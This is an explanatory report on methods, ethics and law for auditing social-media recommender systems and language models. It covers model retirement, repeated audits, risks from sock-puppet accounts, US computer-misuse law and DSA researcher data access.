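Even complete documentation won't be enough to rerun some recent audits after 14 January 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in its standard API. GPT-4o operated the accounts in the persona audit of X. GPT-4.1 chose which videos to like in Pecher and colleagues' audit and classified videos for *The DSA's Blind Spot*. Running these audits as written will then require dedicated access, which OpenAI says is possible in some cases.

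Replacing the model changes the behaviour rule, because the same prompt can lead two models to different decisions. Suppose the old model likes 6% of posts and its replacement likes 12%. The platform now gets twice as many signals about each account's interests and may personalise the feed more strongly. An auditor comparing the two rounds could easily mistake the effect of the new model for a change in the platform.

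An update can have the same effect if the model's name doesn't change. OpenAI lists two versions of GPT-4o, dated 6 August and 20 November 2024. The second date falls in the middle of the experiment on X, so "GPT-4o" alone doesn't identify the version.

To be able to repeat an audit later, an auditor can use a model with downloadable weights and keep a copy. Pecher and colleagues considered several such models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but chose GPT-4.1 because it classified videos most accurately. Using a downloadable model may therefore mean accepting more errors.

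Otherwise, the auditor should compare the old and new models before the old one disappears. Giving both the same stored posts shows how often they would react differently. It doesn't show how those differences build up as the feed responds, so the auditor should also run some live accounts with each model in the same weeks.

### Repeating an audit on a schedule

Mosnar and colleagues recommend repeated, long-term audits instead of single studies. Solarova and colleagues make the same argument about the yearly audits the DSA requires. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, reported that it couldn't get enough evidence to assess all the changes to the recommender system during the audit period. Auditors could run accounts for weeks or months to check whether a setting that gives users more control keeps working after such changes.

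Auditing on a schedule also spreads out the work, since the team maintains one set of software instead of rebuilding an abandoned one three years later. But automated audits still need maintenance, because platforms change. TikTok's page structure changed several times in the two months of the 2025 audit, and each change could have stopped the software.

An auditor can keep the same accounts for years, which shows how a feed develops but makes it hard to separate a change in the algorithm from the effect of the accounts' longer history. Or the auditor can open new accounts each month and treat them all alike, which makes the months easier to compare. Interest lists will still need updating, and the auditor can then run the old and new lists side by side for one round so that the effect of the new list isn't mistaken for a change on the platform.

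Repeated audits are easier for systems that don't adapt to an account's history. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, a system for recurring audits of how language models moderate content on social issues. It covers OpenAI's moderation service, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek (in English and Chinese). The paper notes that most follow-up audits simply repeat a method designed for a single study. Models can still be retired during long-term monitoring. OpenAI is due to shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, so audits will have to move to its successors.

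### Telling a changed algorithm from changed content

Suppose a monthly audit finds that the share of toxic posts in a feed has risen from 6% to 9%. The algorithm may have started to favour toxic posts, or users may be writing more of them. Keeping the audit accounts' behaviour constant doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A feed that shows the newest posts first can serve as a baseline. If its toxic share also rises by half, from 4% to 6%, the increase probably comes from the posts themselves. If it stays at 4%, the algorithm is a more likely cause. On X, however, the algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and those posts could have become more toxic without any change to the algorithm. An auditor can reduce this problem by comparing only posts from followed accounts, which both feeds can include.

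TikTok relies less than other social media platforms on relationships between users to decide who sees which videos, so this comparison is less useful there. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling, and European auditors could use that as a baseline. But TikTok's software also produces that version, so a software change that affects both versions could look like a change in content.

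The timing of a change can also help. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analysed reactions to news outlets' posts and found 11 points at which the average or its variation shifted. It then compared these with the dates of Facebook's announced changes to its feed. A match suggests a link, but some matches will occur by chance. With 11 shifts in four years, a random date has about a one in five chance of falling within two weeks of one.

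Auditors who don't know when a platform changed its algorithm can easily guess wrong. In 2021, Boeker and Urman noticed that the difference between two accounts' feeds regularly dropped around the weekend. They assumed that TikTok was releasing new software and adjusted their data to remove the drops. But people may post and watch different things at weekends, which could have caused the drops without any change to the algorithm.

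Auditors can use published code to narrow down what changed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) used a permanently archived version of X's code, so anyone can repeat their reading of it years from now. Comparing that version with the previous release showed that the 2025 update added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195. But this method misses changes that X makes without releasing new code. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, but X can override that number on its live system.

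## Risks to people and the limits set by law

An ethics board can read a list of 120 search queries in a few minutes and strike out any it objects to. When an account reacts to a feed, nobody knows in advance which videos it will like, so the board can only review the rule for choosing them and the limits on its use. If ten accounts may each watch 200 videos, for example, the board has to approve up to 2,000 likes without knowing who will receive them.

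The rule can also seem harmless as written. An account told to "watch any dieting video to the end and like it" may soon be liking videos that promote starvation. A fixed script is easier to review, but it isn't necessarily safer. Haroon and colleagues' scripts had 100,000 accounts watch 100 YouTube videos each, which makes ten million views before the measurements began. When users start an audit themselves, there is usually no plan to review.

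### Other users, creators and advertisers

In a traditional audit study, employers spend time reading résumés from people who don't exist. An algorithm audit mostly deceives software, but its inputs can still affect people. Liking a video raises its public like count and may lead the platform to show it to others. Suppose 50 audit accounts follow the same rule about dieting videos and all like the same one. Their likes hardly matter if the video already had 20,000, but they triple the count if it had 25. If that video promotes starvation, the audit may have helped it reach real teenagers.

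Following search suggestions carries a similar risk. If Google uses these searches to choose its suggestions, frequent crawls could help preserve a chain of suggestions like the one Haak and Schaer found, which led from a minister's name to a particular town.

Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, points out in a 2022 paper on outside audits that artificial traffic can also raise prices if a company mistakes it for demand. Real customers would then pay more, and the auditor would be measuring a price that the audit had raised.

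Advertisers may have to pay for views by bots. In AdFisher's substance abuse experiment, Google showed the automated browsers 3,309 advertisements for a rehabilitation centre. At an assumed price of $5 per thousand views, these would have cost the centre about $17. Clicks usually cost much more, so an account that never clicks on advertisements costs advertisers less. Skipping advertisements may not save the advertiser money, since it may already have paid for the view, and auditors studying advertising have to look at them anyway.

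Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists who had worked on the Google personalisation study with Hannák, planned to test whether race, gender or age affected how hiring websites ranked candidates. They would invent the job seekers and jobs, and they planned unusually detailed precautions. Every fake profile and job posting would state that it wasn't real, according to *Sandvig v. Barr*, the 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on a lawsuit they had brought. They would also pay any fees and keep the load on the websites minimal, and Wilson already had an ethics board's approval for such projects.

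Labelling the fake applications would keep people from wasting time on them. But a ranking algorithm might also read the labels and put every labelled candidate near the bottom, which would make differences between groups harder to detect. Even a labelled fake candidate could push a real one down an employer's list.

### Volunteers, bystanders and human auditors

Audits with real users collect data about people who never agreed to take part. The Horus browser extension, for example, captured about 22,600 displayed tweets per volunteer, most of them written by other people. Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal began similarly, when people who took an online quiz gave a company access to their friends' data.

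One precaution is to record less. Researchers at New York University built a browser plug-in, Ad Observer, that collected only advertisements, who had placed them and Facebook's explanation of why the user saw them. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) describes Robin, a plug-in that monitors volunteers' browsing only on an approved list of websites. Its safeguards include a consent process and a form for justifying each website on the list. The list fixes part of the audit in advance, even though volunteers choose what to do. Robin will therefore miss a harm on any website that is not on the list.

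Volunteers can also get into trouble with the platform. Consumer Reports warns that a website's terms may forbid volunteers from sharing information about their accounts, or forbid researchers from logging in as them, even with their permission.

Invented accounts, or sock puppets, avoid these problems. An auditor can give one a medical history or sexual orientation that a volunteer might not want to reveal. The accounts in *The DSA's Blind Spot* posed as 16- and 17-year-olds, so no real minor had to watch TikTok for the study.

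People may still have to watch what the accounts find, as the researchers did when they checked AutoLike's classifier by hand. The better an audit steers towards harmful content, the more disturbing material it finds. Language models can review much of this material, but human checks matter most for subjects like self-harm, on which AutoLike's classifier sometimes performed poorly. Users who audit a platform on their own have no employer to limit what they see, and the harm they are testing for may affect them directly, as it did people of colour who tried Portrait AI.

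The table compares some of these precautions.

| Audit | Precaution | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Persona audit of X | Accounts like, follow and read replies, but never post | Likes and follows change other people's counts |
| Wilson and Mislove's hiring test | Labels on fake profiles and jobs | Fake candidates can displace real ones |
| *The DSA's Blind Spot* | Invented minors instead of real ones | TikTok receives false ages, and creators receive likes from bots |
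| Ad Observer | Records only advertisements and their targeting | The platform can still object |
| Robin | Records only approved websites | Pages on those websites can contain other people's data |

### Deceiving the platform

Sock puppets deceive the company as well, and many platforms' terms forbid them. Auditors disguise their test accounts because a company that can recognise them can treat them better than other accounts. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

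Platforms also have good reasons to remove fake accounts, which people use for fraud and to inflate popularity. Consumer Reports accepts that a court might sympathise with a platform that does so. It proposes that large platforms let researchers set up fake accounts openly or appeal their removal, and that the platforms treat these accounts like any others. Setting them up openly would end the deception, but the auditor would then have to trust the platform not to give the accounts special treatment.

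Fake accounts are harder to justify in the public interest when a more honest method would answer the question. Donated records could show what teenagers receive on TikTok without the use of fake accounts, but not how the age stated on an account affects what it receives. Auditors can run many searches without an account.

Ethics boards may not consider everyone an audit affects. In the United States they mainly protect human research subjects, so a study that uses only bots may be exempt from full review. That exemption makes more sense for an audit that reads public search results than for one whose bots "like" thousands of strangers' posts.

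### Computer-misuse law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. Researchers feared that this covered breaking a website's terms of service. In 2016 Wilson, Mislove, Christian Sandvig, another researcher and a journalism organisation sued the government, arguing that making this a crime would violate the constitutional right to free speech. By 2020 only Wilson and Mislove's claim about their own research remained.

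The court ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. A user accesses a site without authorisation only by getting past a barrier that checks who they are, such as the password on someone else's account. Wilson and Mislove would create their own usernames and passwords, so their plan was legal under the Act. The court read the law narrowly because terms of service are long, change often and don't give people fair warning of a crime, and because a broad reading would let every website's owner decide what is a crime.

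Once the court had found that the plan wasn't criminal, it dismissed the case without deciding whether the constitution protects such research. Consumer Reports describes the ruling as if it had been decided on free-speech grounds, but the risk of a conflict with free speech was only one reason for the court's narrow reading of the Act. If Congress amended the Act to make breaking terms of service a crime, auditors would have to argue the constitutional question from the beginning.

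The ruling also left several practical questions open:

- Companies may still be able to sue over a breach of their terms.
- The court didn't decide whether a letter ordering an auditor to stop would make further visits unauthorised.
- It didn't decide whether an auditor may use false or borrowed business credentials. Wilson had once used borrowed ones on CareerBuilder, a job site, but said that the planned research wouldn't involve any.

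The law firm ZwillGen (2020) adds that the decision doesn't bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

Whether a company's letter can force an auditor to stop matters especially for long audits. A script that runs for a day will probably finish before the company notices it, but an account that has spent three weeks responding to a feed might have to stop halfway, and the auditor couldn't replace its history quickly. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, says it would be bizarre for such a letter, which isn't a contract, to have more legal force than terms the user agreed to.

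The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. Department policy forbade this, but he was entitled to use the database for police work, and the court ruled that he had not violated the Act. In an article for Lawfare, the law professor Orin Kerr compares the Act to a set of gates, where the crime is getting past a closed one. He notes that a footnote in the ruling leaves open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too.

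The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* (2022) says that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites isn't enough by itself for federal charges. Proskauer's *DOJ Revises Policy for CFAA Prosecution to Reflect Developments in Web Scraping* (2022) reports that the department gave anti-discrimination research as an example. But a later administration can withdraw the policy, so it protects auditors less than a law would. The department now marks the announcement as archived and possibly outdated. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, the policy also doesn't affect civil lawsuits.

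### Lawsuits by companies

An auditor in the United States therefore probably has more reason to worry about lawsuits than about prison. A company can sue for breach of contract, under a state computer-crime law, or for interference with its property. Courts have disagreed about how much harm a property claim requires. eBay won an order against a company whose software was searching its site, although the harm was small, because other companies might have done the same. In a later case involving Ticketmaster, the court held that collecting information from a public website isn't enough for such a claim without physical harm to the computers. An audit of a few hundred queries is much less likely to cause such harm than one of several million.

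Consumer Reports thinks courts might refuse to enforce terms that prevent testing, because such terms conflict with the public interest. A 2016 US law stops companies from using contracts to ban honest reviews, but it doesn't explicitly protect the testing behind a review. The uncertainty alone can deter a small research team that couldn't afford to fight a large company in court, even if the team would probably win.

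### Personal data and fewer queries in Europe

European data protection law adds a reason to keep an audit small, because its principle of data minimisation lets anyone who handles personal data use only what they need for their purpose. Le Merrer and colleagues observe that the law puts simple audits at a disadvantage. An auditor who tests a job-matching site with real people's résumés needs a legal basis for using them, such as consent. Inventing the résumés mostly avoids this problem, even if the audit is technically more complicated. Violations can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of revenue, and in France, collecting personal data by unfair or unlawful means can bring a prison sentence of up to five years.

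Interactive methods could help auditors comply with the law because they often need fewer queries. In the stricter of its two tests on biographies, BAFA sent the model about 1,400 fewer texts than a stratified sample needed. But the auditor would still have to collect and label the whole pool of about 50,000 texts before BAFA could choose among them. Selecting queries step by step therefore reduces the amount of data the auditor shares without reducing the amount it holds. Stopping a random sample early reduces both, provided the auditor collects records only as they are needed.

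Other audit goals can require sharing or collecting more personal data. Hiding an audit inside a larger set of queries, as Godinot and colleagues propose, gives the company more personal data if the queries contain any. To measure noise in a feed, an auditor needs more accounts, and each additional account records more posts by real people.

Breaking the rules can also weaken the evidence. Le Merrer and colleagues explain that a judge in a French civil case may refuse evidence obtained unlawfully or unfairly. The judge may still accept it if the violation was necessary to prove the claim and proportionate to what is at stake, which is harder to argue if a less intrusive audit would have worked. The judge then decides how much weight to give the evidence. Conclusions drawn from a surrogate model are easier to dispute than a recorded advertisement that plainly breaks the law, which is easy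 to confirm by hand.

European whistleblower protection doesn't cover most outside auditors, because it applies only to people who learned of a violation through their work with the organisation concerned.

Rules on children's privacy could also affect accounts that pose as minors. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms against age checks that unambiguously identify users. If platforms follow this advice, auditors may still be able to open accounts with invented ages. Stricter checks could force auditors to use false documents, which would be harder to defend than entering a false date of birth.

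### Audits that platforms stopped

A platform can object to an audit even if it uses real people instead of fake accounts. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the NYU researchers behind the Ad Observer plug-in, which effectively halted their study. Facebook cited users' privacy, although according to Consumer Reports the plug-in shared nothing that identified the volunteers or their friends. Critics suspected that the company didn't want outsiders to learn how it targets ads. A year later the project still offered a searchable database of ads but didn't disclose where its data came from.

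AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, ended a similar project the same summer. Its volunteers had used a browser extension to record their Instagram feeds. AlgorithmWatch said it stopped because Facebook, which owns Instagram, had threatened legal action. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

It is harder to tell why a platform removes sock puppets. TikTok's bans during the 2025 audit may have been a routine measure against bots. Consumer Reports notes that ordinary fake-account detection can end an audit as effectively as a deliberate attempt to block it.

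### What the Digital Services Act gives researchers

The European Union has tried to make researchers less dependent on platforms' voluntary cooperation. Article 40 of the DSA gives them two ways to get data from the largest platforms and search engines. The first lets researchers request data that the public can already see, and non-profit organisations can qualify as well as universities. The second lets a national regulator vet researchers and require a platform to give them non-public data for a study of systemic risks in the EU. A delegated act setting out the detailed procedure for the second route took effect on 29 October 2025.

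Access to non-public data could fill an important gap in audits that steer accounts, because a platform's records could show how many real users behave like those accounts. But Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Platforms prefer to interpret the term as predefined, anonymised totals. An auditor who had only the total views of dieting videos couldn't work out how many people watched several in a row.

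The vetting process also favours plans made in advance. Researchers must explain why they need the data they request and why the request is proportionate. If they find gambling promotions while studying dieting videos, their original request may not cover the data they need to follow up. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, describes Article 40 as helpful but "not a perfect solution".

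Article 40 covers data that a platform already has. It doesn't permit auditors to create sock puppets or protect them if a platform sues them for breaking its terms. A platform has no record of how it would have treated a particular 15-year-old who gave their age as 30, so an auditor has to run a test to find out. The auditors whom platforms hire for the yearly audits under the DSA are in a better position, because their contracts can authorise such tests.

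Enforcement has begun to help researchers who collect public data. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because X's terms banned eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed corrective measures in July 2026. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry them out, so the deadline is in January 2027. Until then, it is too early to say how much access will improve.

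The rules now cover more of the systems that people want to audit. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large services in August 2026. Peers also notes that EU case law hasn't yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court. Researchers whom a platform turns away may therefore have to wait for regulators to act.

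On 4 December 2026 the Commission invited the public to comment on how the DSA has worked and what should change. *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) reports that people have six weeks to respond, and that the review will consider what role outside groups should play in enforcement. Auditors could respond by asking for legal protection for sock puppets, which Article 40 doesn't provide.
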